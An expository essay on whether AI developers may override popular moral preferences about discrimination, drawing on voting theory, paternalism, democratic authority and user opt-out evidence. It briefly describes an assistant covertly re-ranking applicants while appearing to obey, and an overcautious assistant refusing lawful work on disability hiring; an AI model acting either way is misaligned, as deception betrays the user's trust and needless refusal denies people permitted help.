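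It is hard to tell whether voters are right more or less than half the time on moral questions. Weather forecasts can be checked against what happens, but scoring voters requires an agreed list of correct answers, and people who disagree about discrimination will disagree about the list. Large majorities once accepted slavery and the subordination of women, but anyone who counts those as errors is relying on moral views that most people hold today. Designers have no better record, so they can't simply assume that the public is right 45% of the time and they are right 55% of the time.

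The voters are not independent either. People pick up moral views from the same families, schools and media, and respondents to one survey all read the same question. If 99 voters follow 11 opinion leaders, nine voters to each, and each leader has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 63% of the time. If each leader has a 45% chance, the majority is right about 37% of the time. So shared influences make a large majority weaker evidence about whether a view is right, whether individual voters tend to be right or wrong. A design team's unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence when its members have spent years in the same profession.

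There can still be indirect evidence about a particular question. Bigman and Gray found large majorities both for saving women and for ignoring sex, depending on whether people could choose equal treatment. If cars should ignore sex, the first majority is weak evidence of how cars should behave. A majority is also suspect if it has its facts wrong, profits from its own answer or has almost no support among those who would bear the burden. None of this gives a value for p, but it can help a designer decide which majorities to be suspicious of. The theorem doesn't apply where people are reporting what they would enjoy rather than what they think is right, because there is no correct answer for them to find.

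### A fixed floor beneath preferences

Kazeev and Phan would settle this with a minimum standard for AI, which they call a floor, rather than argue it case by case. The goal is competence, meaning the ability to solve the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how the AI may pursue that goal, so it may not tell a helpful lie, however much good the lie would do. If the AI can't help within those limits, it refuses.

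They argue that the floor rules out many popular values. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe was never justifiable, so an AI that followed local opinion might help its users pay one. Some of their other figures are weaker evidence of popular approval. For example, 68% of Europeans in one survey agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but people can agree with that and still be furious about it.

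Critics object that any such floor reflects the values of the people who wrote it, and that this one comes from the European Enlightenment. Neuman makes a related point about language models that consistently favour rights, inclusion and tolerance. Those values may be defensible, but calling the models unbiased treats one morality, with its own particular history, as the neutral standard for judging all others.

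Kazeev and Phan accept that their floor comes out of a tradition. Their reply is that each part of it has a test outside public opinion. Reality decides whether a statement is accurate, results show whether advice was competent, and developers can check an AI's honesty by comparing what it says with its own internal probabilities. They test lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably and impersonally. This is a good answer on accuracy, since the share of the world's children who have had a vaccine is the same in every culture. It is less convincing on lawfulness, because someone has to decide that impersonal rules matter more than loyalty to relatives, and people in different societies disagree about that. Nor do the tests themselves explain why an AI should care about passing them. (They would let an AI adapt to local date formats and diets, but not to imperial units, which they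 call an offence against common sense.)

A bigger weakness, for anyone concerned with discrimination, is that the floor doesn't mention equal treatment. A site that ranks a minority lower could do so accurately, openly and, in some countries, legally. Kazeev and Phan say that their commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but a government could segregate castes by rules that its officials apply consistently. They also report that most people in much of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality, and that 67 countries criminalise gay sex. A chatbot required to be accurate couldn't call same-sex attraction a disease, but it could still leave same-sex couples out of every story it writes. If the law required this, Kazeev and Phan would have the developer comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission.

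Kazeev and Phan's test for when an AI should adapt to local values makes this worse. Under this test, an AI may take either side of a dispute if no outside benchmark shows that one side is right and both sides respect the floor. They list gender roles among the values that have no such benchmark. A majority's preference that women stay at home could therefore pass the test as long as the majority made no false claims about women, though Kazeev and Phan clearly don't want an AI to reproduce misogyny.

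Developers who want to rule out discrimination have to add equal treatment to the floor themselves and defend it as a moral principle. The floor then loses the advantage of an outside test and more obviously reflects its designers' values. But designers who follow the majority, or let each user decide, are also acting on a moral view about whose wishes should count. The principle should therefore be judged by the reasons for it. Those reasons are strong for sex and ethnicity, because Savulescu and colleagues find no reasonable moral theory that would justify preferring one sex or ethnic group when lives are at stake. A rule that cars must ignore age doesn't have the same support. Designers may still adopt one, but they would be taking a side in a reasonable dispute and would need some authority to settle it for everybody else.

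## Paternalism and the right to decide

When a developer overrules people's preference, they can object that it is treating them like children, or that nobody gave it the right to decide. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 700 from the local ethnic majority and 300 from a minority. An employer there asks an AI hiring assistant to put majority applicants first, and 600 of the adults think employers should be free to do this. The assistant refuses because its developer built it to refuse such requests.

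This refusal protects the applicants, not the employer, so it isn't paternalistic. The objection that the company lacks authority is harder to answer. Being right about discrimination doesn't give a company authority over people who disagree, but withholding its own help requires much less authority than settling the matter for a whole society. That difference shrinks as employers come to depend on one assistant, or on several with the same rules.

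### Whose good the refusal serves

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others, which is known as the harm principle. He thought a person's own good, "either physical or moral", was a good reason to argue with them but not to compel them. He meant the principle to limit the pressure of public opinion as well as legal punishment.

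Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about external preferences) defines paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism* as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only for their own benefit. The hiring assistant may restrict the employer without consent, but it does so for the applicants' benefit, so it doesn't meet this definition.

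Gerald Dworkin counts a ban on making cigarettes as paternalistic, even though it restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, because smokers who know the risk have agreed to take it. A ban on air pollution is not paternalistic, because people who breathe a factory's smoke have not agreed to it. Minority applicants have likewise not agreed to the employer's rule, except perhaps a few. Protecting those few from it would be paternalistic towards them, but the rule would also apply to all the others.

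The harm is being turned down for a job because of one's ethnicity and, if many employers do the same, having few other places to apply. Rejection alone can't be the harm, because every hiring decision disappoints somebody.

The developer might add that the refusal also helps the employer, who wants good workers and will find better ones by considering everybody. This reason is paternalistic, but only mildly, because it corrects the employer's means and not their goal. It doesn't apply to an employer who would knowingly accept a worse worker from the majority. The harm to applicants is a reason to refuse in both cases.

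Imagining a similar request that affects nobody else helps separate these mixed motives. Suppose the employer isn't hiring and wants help with a private diary entry about preferring their own ethnic group. If the developer blocks the entry because such thoughts are bad for the employer's character, it is being paternalistic about morals. If it blocks the entry because the thoughts are wrong, whether or not they damage anyone's character, it is enforcing morality for its own sake. Philosophers call this legal moralism when a state does it.

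The British judge Patrick Devlin defended legal moralism in a debate with H. L. A. Hart around 1960, arguing that the criminal law may protect a society's shared morality (Wall 2023). But his argument applies only if the public shares the morality that the law enforces, so a developer can't use it to justify overruling a preference that most people hold.

### Refusing, hiding, steering and lecturing

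A developer can have a good reason for a correction and still carry it out badly. The most honest method is to decline openly. If an employer asks an assistant to rank job applicants by ethnicity, the assistant says it won't and offers to rank them by experience. The employer then knows the request was refused, and can sort the applications by hand, try another company or complain.

Hiding an option takes away the employer's chance to object. Suppose the assistant can also sort applicants by distance from the workplace, which favours the majority in this town because they live closer. The developer may have good grounds for removing this option, but if it does so silently, the employer won't know there was anything to object to. Gerald Dworkin counts withholding information that someone has a right to as a clear interference with their liberty or autonomy.

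Covert steering, in which the assistant appears to accept the instruction but secretly moves minority applicants up the list, is worse. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised nudges, which change how choices are presented but leave all of them available, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. They defended nudges as a way to help people reach their own goals, but covert steering works against the employer's goal. It also deceives the employer, who believes that the list follows their instruction.

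Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, warn that an AI system designed to help people flourish can become paternalistic if it has hidden values and pushes users towards them. They want users and communities to choose the system's goals. This is a good rule for decisions about a user's own life, but when an employer uses an AI system in hiring, the employer's consent can't settle how the system treats the applicants.

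A lecture interferes least, because the employer can ignore it, and Mill recommended persuasion even where he ruled out compulsion. But several paragraphs on the evils of prejudice make it seem that the developer is trying to improve the employer, when its actual aim is to protect applicants. One sentence stating that aim would be enough.

### Why experts may not simply rule

The developer's staff may have thought about discrimination far more carefully than the town's residents. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones are. But he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor is permitted to operate mainly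 because the patient has consented, and the doctor's skill is only a reason for the patient to consent.

The argument for expert rule needs the extra premise that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund tests this premise on Catholics. If it were true, Catholics would have the right to rule everybody as long as their doctrine was correct. If they were also powerful enough, only they would need to decide whether it was correct. Replacing Catholics with economists or a company's ethicists doesn't improve the argument.

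Estlund says that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which can include mistaken ones but not crazy or vicious ones. If people object because they think their own race should rule others, their objection doesn't count. Rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people can doubt who the experts are, or suspect them of sharing a bias that nobody has identified yet.

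By this standard, residents who consider the minority inferior can't block the developer's rule. Others might say that families who have lived in the town for generations have a stronger claim to its scarce jobs. That is a poor reason to sort people by ethnicity, because some minority families may have been there just as long, but it isn't obviously vicious. Even after setting aside the bigots' objections, the developer must still justify its rule in a way the other residents can accept.

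Quong (2010) objects in *The distribution of authority* that rule by experts involves no more authority than democracy does. People outvoted by their neighbours have to obey, just like people overruled by experts. Quong thinks Estlund assumes without argument that equal shares of power need less justification than unequal ones, and suggests a defence of that assumption based on Rawls. The objection weakens Estlund's argument more than his conclusion, since anyone who believes in political equality still needs a reason to give experts extra power.

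Equality can't be the only thing that matters, though, or towns could settle disputes by tossing a coin, which gives nobody more influence than anyone else. Estlund compares democracy to trial by jury. Juries sometimes convict innocent people, but within limits a jailer has a duty to follow the verdict, because trials tend to reach the right answer by a method that reasonable people can accept. A developer's internal review might also tend to reach the right answer, but outsiders have no reason to believe this if they can't see how it works.

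### Waldron's case against judicial review

Many countries rely on courts to stop majorities from mistreating minorities. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that judges should not have the final say over laws passed by an elected legislature. He assumes a society with reasonably good democratic institutions and courts, where most people take individual and minority rights seriously but disagree in good faith about what those rights are.

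Waldron imagines a citizen who loses such a dispute and asks about the people who decided it, "Why them? Why not me?" A legislature can answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in electing its members, whose votes then counted equally. The US Supreme Court has a weaker answer. Elected politicians choose its nine judges, but the judges don't answer to voters afterwards. They also settle disagreements by majority vote, although they represent nobody. Waldron also thinks judges reason no better about rights, because precedents and the wording of legal texts distract them from the moral question.

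A common reply is that minorities need protection from the tyranny of the majority. Waldron points out that losing a vote isn't the same as suffering tyranny. He distinguishes the people who win the vote (the decisional majority) from the larger group whose interests are at stake in it (the topical majority). The worrying cases are those where the two coincide. In the town, this would happen if all 600 supporters of the employer's rule belonged to the local majority, the group that would get the jobs. As on the dating site, we can't tell from the total alone whether they do.

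Waldron accepts that the argument may fail when prejudice isolates a minority so that it can't find political allies. Judges might then protect the minority better than politicians would, because judges have less to fear from angry voters. But this works only if judges are less prejudiced than the public, and Waldron thinks defenders of the courts assume this too readily. Developers also have to be less prejudiced than the public. If a company's staff shared the town's prejudice, they could build it into the assistant, and the minority couldn't vote them out.

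Ronald Dworkin replied that democracy requires equal status, so a majority may not vote it away. If a group of terrorists votes on a captive's fate, giving the captive a vote doesn't make the decision legitimate. For the same reason, citizens have no duty to accept the decisions of a majority that doesn't treat them with equal concern and respect. In his view, a court that correctly strikes down a discriminatory law therefore doesn't damage democracy.

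Waldron answers that no real political system meets the condition if it requires citizens to hold the correct view of one another's rights. If they need only take those rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are, people can meet the condition and still disagree, so a vote among them remains legitimate. He adds that the choice of procedure matters even when the dispute is about democracy itself, since women could still object to a procedure that excluded them.

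This is a good answer for abortion and affirmative action, where, as Waldron notes, people's opinions often don't follow their personal stakes, but it is much less convincing for the employer's request. A majority that wants the jobs for itself has to explain how that is consistent with any understanding of the minority's right to equal treatment. If it can't, it isn't disagreeing about that right in good faith, and Dworkin's objection applies.

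The dispute over age in car crashes is different, and closely resembles one of Waldron's examples. If an overcrowded lifeboat has to lose a passenger, the others shouldn't vote on who it will be. But if one person suggests drawing straws and another suggests that the oldest should go, Waldron thinks a majority vote is a fair way to choose between the two rules. By the same reasoning, a legislature could vote on whether cars may consider age. The vote would be fairer in a country than in the lifeboat, because most young voters can expect to be old one day, while everybody in the lifeboat already knows who the oldest is.

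Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, defends the courts by arguing that they and legislatures should both have a veto over laws that may violate fundamental rights. This makes sense if leaving people unprotected is worse than protecting them too much. He does not claim that courts understand rights better than legislatures. Rosalind Dixon argues for a weaker kind of review, in which the legislature can override the court.

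A developer's refusal adds another veto. An unnecessary refusal usually harms applicants less than a discriminatory ranking does, but it can also block things that protect people. For example, an overcautious assistant might refuse to help set up a lawful training scheme for disabled applicants because the request mentions disability.

### How a developer differs from a court or legislature

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private companies now in effect exercise public authority without the public's authorisation. A company can improve its procedures by publishing a constitution for its models, but this doesn't give the document a credible link to an identifiable political community. One American company's rule could affect hiring in fifty countries, none of whose voters chose its writers. Consulting a sample of the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, doesn't create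 that link as long as the company decides which answers to adopt.

A company also writes, interprets and enforces its own rules, whereas a democratic state divides this work between separate institutions. The company can change a rule overnight, but it can't fine or imprison the employer. In this respect the hiring assistant's refusal is like that of a printer who won't print a job advertisement telling the minority not to apply. The printer has no authority over the employer and doesn't need any to decide what to print.

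The comparison fits less well as people come to depend on the company. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the risk to human rights is greatest when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. If most employers in a region used the same hiring assistant, it could easily meet all four conditions. Applicants would be worse off than employers, since they don't choose the assistant and may never learn how it ranked them.

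*Digital Domination* (2025) recommends giving users more power over algorithms and creating political institutions, including supranational ones, to hold developers to account. Giving users more power would protect the employer from the developer. But an employer who could switch off the rule against ethnic rankings would have more power over applicants, so only the institutions would protect both the employer and the applicants.

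### When built-in rules coerce users

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether moral experts or the people an AI affects should choose its rules. They distinguish authority, which lets someone give others a reason to act by issuing a command, from coercion, which restricts what others are free to do. A self-driving car with a built-in speed limit, for example, keeps its passenger from going faster without issuing a command. They consider coercion the more pressing danger and hold the people who set the rules, not the AI, responsible for it.

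One of their examples is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or go to a shop, the refusal isn't coercive, just as a supermarket doesn't coerce its customers by selling only vegan food. It would become coercive if that assistant were the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, so that buying meat without it was very difficult.

The same refusal can therefore restrict one employer and hardly affect another. At three minutes per application, a shop can sort 40 applications by hand in two hours, while a large company with 4,000 would need 200 hours. More competition between developers would help only if their rules differed, since an employer refused by all ten developers has no alternative supplier. For this reason, Steingrüber and Baum want safeguards against excessive uniformity as well as monopoly.

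They argue that anyone who wants to replace expert rules with democratic ones because of coercion has to show four things:

- An AI's rules can coerce its users.
- The coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure would justify it.
- Experts couldn't prevent or justify it in some other way.

They find difficulties with all four. People usually call the coercion unjustified because nobody can prove which moral rules are correct. But if morality is that uncertain, it is also harder to be sure that coercion is wrong. Experts could use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness, which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer is 90% sure that helping the employer discriminate would be seriously wrong (−10) and allows a 10% chance that it would be good (+5). If refusing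 scores 0, helping scores:

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 5 = −8.5

So the developer should refuse. But the employer can dispute every number in the calculation, and Estlund's question about what gives the developer the authority to decide remains unanswered.

Democratic procedures also have problems, since somebody has to choose the voting rules before anyone can vote, and people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too thin to regulate an AI. Experts could avoid coercing users by making sure that assistants with different rules are available. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgment and public participation may work best, at least for some uses, together with safeguards against monopoly.

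A meat-eater restricted by one assistant's rule can solve the problem by switching to another assistant. An employer can switch too, but a rival assistant that ranks by ethnicity would restore the employer's freedom at the expense of applicants, who can't switch. The case for offering users a choice of rules is therefore strongest where users bear the consequences themselves. If every assistant refused to rank by ethnicity, this might well coerce some employers, but the aim would be to prevent harm to others, the only purpose for which Mill allowed compulsion.

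### Where the authority could come from

Existing law is the strongest support for the hiring assistant's refusal. American and European legislatures have banned ethnic discrimination in recruitment, and the Belgian door company Feryn was not exempt because its customers wanted it to discriminate. The law also answers the objection of Waldron's citizen, since the 600 supporters could vote for the legislature like everyone else and can campaign to change the law. In a country whose law allowed employers to prefer the majority, the developer could still decline to take part, as the printer could, but it couldn't claim that the public had authorised its rule. If the law required the preference, the developer might have to stop selling the assistant there.

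Where the law leaves room for reasonable disagreement, a citizens' assembly could help. For example, the town might debate whether the assistant may favour long-standing residents, which might count as indirect discrimination. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, report that people more readily accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair and inclusive. But assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members. If organisers drew 50 people at random, a group making up 3% of the population would be left out about one time in five. And if an assembly voted to put majority applicants first, the minority could object to that decision as strongly as to the original survey.

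Developers can more easily publish their reasons. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the Moral Machine team accepts that policy experts may dismiss public preferences they find problematic, but says they should think carefully about how to explain this to the public. It also suggests using public preferences as a tiebreaker when experts disagree. The employer can learn from an explanation why the assistant won't rank by ethnicity, but not why the developer gets to make that rule. Publishing the explanation is still useful because people can't challenge a rule they haven't seen.

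An appeal is most useful when the assistant applies a good rule badly. Suppose the employer needs someone to answer phone calls in the majority's language, and the assistant refuses to consider language skills because they are a proxy for ethnicity. A reviewer could look at the job and allow the request. The reviewer should be independent of the developer, which would otherwise be judging its own rule. Applicants also need a right of appeal, and they can't use it unless someone tells them that an assistant ranked them.

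Consent from the affected groups seems the most direct source of authority, but a group can accept a rule that some of its members reject. If 240 of the 300 minority residents accepted the employer's rule, the other 60 would still face discrimination they hadn't agreed to. Majority applicants are affected too, because they lose an advantage if the assistant refuses to rank by ethnicity. If the developer needed both groups' consent, each could veto what the other wanted, and the assistant could neither rank by ethnicity nor refuse to. The developer could avoid this by letting people veto a rule that treats them worse because of their ethnicity, but not the removal of a rule that treats them better. But this assumes a right to equal treatment, so consent can't be what justifies that right.

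## Will people stop using a system that departs from their preferences?

Even a correction made with good reasons and proper authority can achieve little, because people may refuse to use the corrected system. This refusal is called an ethical opt-out. The best-known evidence comes from 2015 surveys in which Americans approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people, but were reluctant to buy one.

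Those surveys measured people's fear for themselves and their families. They don't show how many people would give up a car because it treats men and women equally. When some ChatGPT users left over OpenAI's military contract in 2026, daily use fell only slightly. Studies of laws have produced conflicting findings on whether people come to accept a rule they dislike or oppose it more strongly.

### A better rule that nobody uses

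In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argue that even if ethicists agreed on the best moral rules for a machine, those rules would do no good if people disliked them enough to refuse to use it. Their main example is a car that always minimises total harm, even when this endangers its own passengers. If this repels buyers so much that they keep driving themselves, the car prevents no deaths, not even in ordinary crashes that involve no dilemma.

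People can opt out of other systems by declining to register as organ donors or by voting for judges who promise not to use sentencing algorithms. Opting out can harm other people. If a donor stays out of a kidney exchange because of its priority rules, a patient who had no say in those rules may miss a transplant.

Bonnefon and colleagues take no side on whether designers should change the rules to suit the public or persuade the public to accept them. They say that in either case designers need to know what people find acceptable. So the claim that people will opt out is a prediction about consequences, and its importance depends on how many would actually leave.

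### Approving of a car and buying it

The same three researchers had published the surveys in *Science* in 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their paper with notes. They ran six surveys on Mechanical Turk with 1,928 Americans, who earned 25 cents each. The table gives the main results from four of the surveys.

| What participants judged | Participants | Result |
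|---|---|---|
| Whether it is more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians | 182 | 76% said yes |
| How likely they were to buy a car, imagining a relative on board | 259 | Median of 50 if it protects passengers, 19 if it minimises deaths |
| How many of 100 points to give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people | 267 | Median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying one |
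| How likely they were to buy a car that might sacrifice its passengers | 393 | Median of 59 without government regulation, 21 with it |

In one survey, 76% of people approved of the self-sacrificing car. In another, the median rating for willingness to buy it was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, which doesn't mean that 19% would buy it. The second survey is better evidence of a gap, because the same people judged the car's morality and their own willingness to buy it. Approval also depended on the number of lives at stake, and only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

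The researchers call this a social dilemma. Each person is safest in a car that protects its passengers while everyone else rides in cars that minimise deaths, so few people would choose a car that minimises deaths if both kinds were on sale. A law could require such cars, but on average participants opposed one, and they said they would be much less likely to buy a self-driving car if it were passed. The researchers warned that the law could delay the adoption of self-driving cars for so long that it caused more deaths than it prevented. They also cautioned that opinions on such a new issue might change.

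People who approve of an impartial rule but won't ride in a car that might kill them are protecting their own safety, not defending a discriminatory rule. A buyer has no comparable reason to avoid a car that ignores pedestrians' sex or social status. Such a car might even attract buyers, since 89.9% of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred to let cars that ignore personal features drive on the road.

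### Whether the examples create the conflict

*MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* (Furey and Hill, 2020) argues that the conflict between moral cars and cars people will buy comes from a narrow choice of examples. When asked only whether to kill one person or five, people decide by the number of deaths. But most people also think a parent may let a runaway trolley kill five strangers instead of diverting it towards the parent's own four children.

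In another of their examples, a car must hit one of two vehicles, one with a passenger wearing a seat belt and the other with a passenger who isn't. Hitting the belted passenger's vehicle would probably save more lives, but it would penalise the person who took care. Furey and Hill conclude that ordinary morality isn't just about minimising deaths, so people who want a car that protects their family may also consider that choice moral.

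This is a good reason not to treat the 76% as support for minimising deaths in every crash. But the 2016 surveys also asked participants to imagine a relative in the car. They rated the sacrifice as less moral in that case, though their average rating stayed above the midpoint. The trolley example also concerns a parent's duty to their own children, and a manufacturer has no such duty to favour one customer's family over another's.

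Furey and Hill also say that the Moral Machine has made the public needlessly wary of self-driving cars. Bonnefon and colleagues report an experiment in which half of the 264 participants who had never heard of the dilemmas read three of them before answering questions about self-driving cars, and the other half read them afterwards. The order made no discernible difference to how safe they expected the cars to be or how likely they were to buy one. This result doesn't support the idea that merely discussing the dilemmas puts buyers off, though a few minutes' reading can't reproduce years of news coverage.

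### A break-even condition

When a correction makes some people stop using a system, the benefits they lose may outweigh the good the correction does, depending on the size of each. Suppose each user gains a benefit b, and the system's discrimination causes an average harm of h per user. Correcting the discrimination removes the harm but reduces the number of users from a0 to a1.

Total without the correction: a0 × (b − h)

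Total with the correction: a1 × b

The correction does more good when the second total is larger, which means:

a1 / a0 > 1 − h / b

If the harm is a tenth of the benefit (h/b = 0.1), the correction does more good than no correction only if the system keeps more than 90% of its users. If it starts with 1,000 users, fewer than 100 can leave. This assumes that people who leave get no benefit from anything else, and that the correction doesn't reduce the benefit to those who stay.

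If purchases fell in proportion to the 2016 median ratings, from 59 to 21, the corrected car would keep only 36% of its buyers. Removing the discrimination would then be worthwhile only if the discrimination cancelled out more than 64% of the car's benefit. But ratings of likelihood aren't sales, and those participants were rating cars that might sacrifice them.

For self-driving cars, h/b may be tiny. Furey and Hill argue that even cars that chose wrongly in dilemmas would save vastly more lives by avoiding ordinary crashes. If discrimination cost one life for every 1,000 the cars saved, the condition would require corrected cars to keep more than 99.9% of their users. On this calculation, correction is therefore hardest to justify where the system does the most good, even though the people it discriminates against may be killed.

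### Whether a threat to leave should count

Many people would object that a company shouldn't trade equal treatment against the number of users. This trade-off gives stronger prejudice more influence, because more prejudiced users are more likely to leave. The customer-preference defence that a US appeal court rejected in Wynn Oil's case had the same defect. Users who knew that a company made this trade-off could also exaggerate how many of them would leave.

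The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose each of the dating site's 1,000 members gets a benefit of 10, and the harm averages 1 per member but falls entirely on the 200 people in group B, so each of them loses 5. The site then provides a total of 9,000. If it corrects the ranking and 150 members of group A leave, the total falls to 8,500. By the formula, the correction has failed, even though every member of group B now gets 10 instead of 5 and the people who left did so because they preferred no service to an equal one.

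This makes the formula a poor reason to keep discriminating when people who leave harm only themselves. It is a better reason when their leaving harms others. For example, Group B may have fewer people to meet, or a pedestrian can die because someone refused a safer car. Even then, the company could first try to keep users without disadvantaging anyone, such as by lowering the price.

### One company or all of them

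Like the door installers in Belgium, a company that corrects its system alone can lose customers to its rivals. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed active chatbot users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the products they used, 82% had used at least two in the past six months. Content filtering was one of their most common complaints, and Grok attracted users through its content policy. The researchers recruited mostly through technology forums, so their respondents probably switch more readily than ordinary users. But the results suggest a chatbot company can easily lose keen users over a refusal.

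For society, switching is less costly than giving up the technology. Suppose again that each of 1,000 users gains 10 and the average harm is 1. One company corrects its system and 400 users move to an equally useful rival that still discriminates:

600 × 10 + 400 × 9 = 9,600

This total is better than the original 9,000, although the company has lost 40% of its customers. If every user moved, the figure would return to 9,000, and the company would have lost all its customers without improving the total.

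If a rule binds every company, people who reject it can only give up the technology, so the break-even condition applies again. If 30 people give it up, the total is 970 × 10 = 9,700, slightly better than when one company acts alone. If 100 give it up, nothing is gained. A binding rule therefore works best when people have no attractive alternative to using the product. European drivers, for example, still had to buy insurance after the 2012 ban on sex-based prices, but someone who dislikes self-driving cars can usually keep driving themselves.

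Regulators have imposed binding rules on cars for a similar reason before. Bonnefon and colleagues cite bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, which many regulators banned because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Leaving the choice to buyers would have let them endanger people who had no say in the purchase.

### Users who left over values in 2026

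Cases where users actually left a system are better evidence than survey ratings. In February 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let its chatbot, Claude, be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Defense Department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, but that many users were angry and an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers.

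*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower. On 28 February, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day. Two days later, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's daily American users were only 2% below the previous week's level. By the break-even formula, a correction that caused a lasting 2% fall in users would be worthwhile if it prevented harm greater than 2% of the benefit.

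The longer record doesn't suggest a mass departure either. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly app users in June, up 62% in a year (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Its market share fell below 50% for the first time that month (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026), but a growing product can lose share because its rivals grow faster. Consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini, despite the uproar over its historical pictures two years earlier.

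The users who left over the Pentagon deal also wanted more moral restraint from OpenAI, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what people would do if a company refused to act on a prejudice they held. It does suggest that a burst of uninstalls can make the loss of users look much larger than it is.

Some dissatisfied users protest instead of leaving. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined posts from a campaign to keep OpenAI's older model GPT-4o available. About a third of the reasons the researchers identified concerned users' rights, legitimacy, public value or social ethics, and another 17% concerned the lack of an equivalent alternative. People with these concerns may keep using a product while objecting to how the company treats them, so the number of departures can understate the opposition to a change.

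### Whether opinion follows a rule

Use of a system may recover if people come to accept a correction. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck describe two studies in which they looked for this kind of change around the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples could marry nationwide.

According to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), Tankard and Paluck gave 1,673 participants a made-up expert opinion before the Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage. It said that a ruling in favour was either very likely or very unlikely. Participants led to expect a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were themselves somewhat more supportive. Tankard and Paluck also surveyed another 1,063 people five times before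 and after the real decision. Their estimates of public support jumped after it, but their own opinions didn't reliably change.

People's beliefs about what others think could still affect whether they keep using a corrected system. Someone who privately wants group B ranked lower may accept equal ranking if they believe that most other people do. But a dating company doesn't have the Supreme Court's standing, and even the Court's rulings don't always make people think the public agrees with them. Clark, Paluck and colleagues found in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* that people perceived more public support for abortion after the 2022 ruling against it, though the ruling didn't directly influence their personal opinions. The researchers think that extensive coverage of opposition to the decision contributed. Loud protests against a company's correction could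 likewise convince its users that hardly anyone agrees with it.

Personal attitudes may change over a longer period. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study of about a million visitors to a website that tests for bias. In states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, anti-gay bias then fell about twice as fast as before. In the 15 states that hadn't, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court imposed legalisation. This fits the idea that people resist rules from outside more than rules their own representatives adopt. But support for same-sex marriage was already lower in those 15 states, which may explain the difference instead.

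### Evidence of backlash

The strongest evidence that a rule can turn people against equality comes from *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash* (Wheaton, 2022). In the 1970s and 1980s, many American states added Equal Rights Amendments to their constitutions, declaring that men and women have equal rights. Wheaton compared changes in attitudes in these states with those in states without an amendment. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from equality to inequality between the sexes. After an amendment passed, the share of men on the equality side fell by about 15 percentage points relative to the other states. Women's views didn't change significantly.

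Wheaton found a similar result when comparing counties on either side of a state border, and the effect was still visible decades later. Wheaton argues that people express their views more strongly when a law threatens to draw their children and neighbours away from those views. The stronger backlash among men with children supports this explanation. Women's entry into the workforce, which happened without a comparable declaration, produced no such backlash.

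These amendments had passed in referendums, so they didn't correct a majority preference. If a law that most voters approved can provoke this reaction, a law imposed against the majority might provoke a stronger one. But the amendments were prominent and largely symbolic. A company that quietly stops a ranking from favouring one group gives users less to react to, although it still owes them an explanation if they ask.

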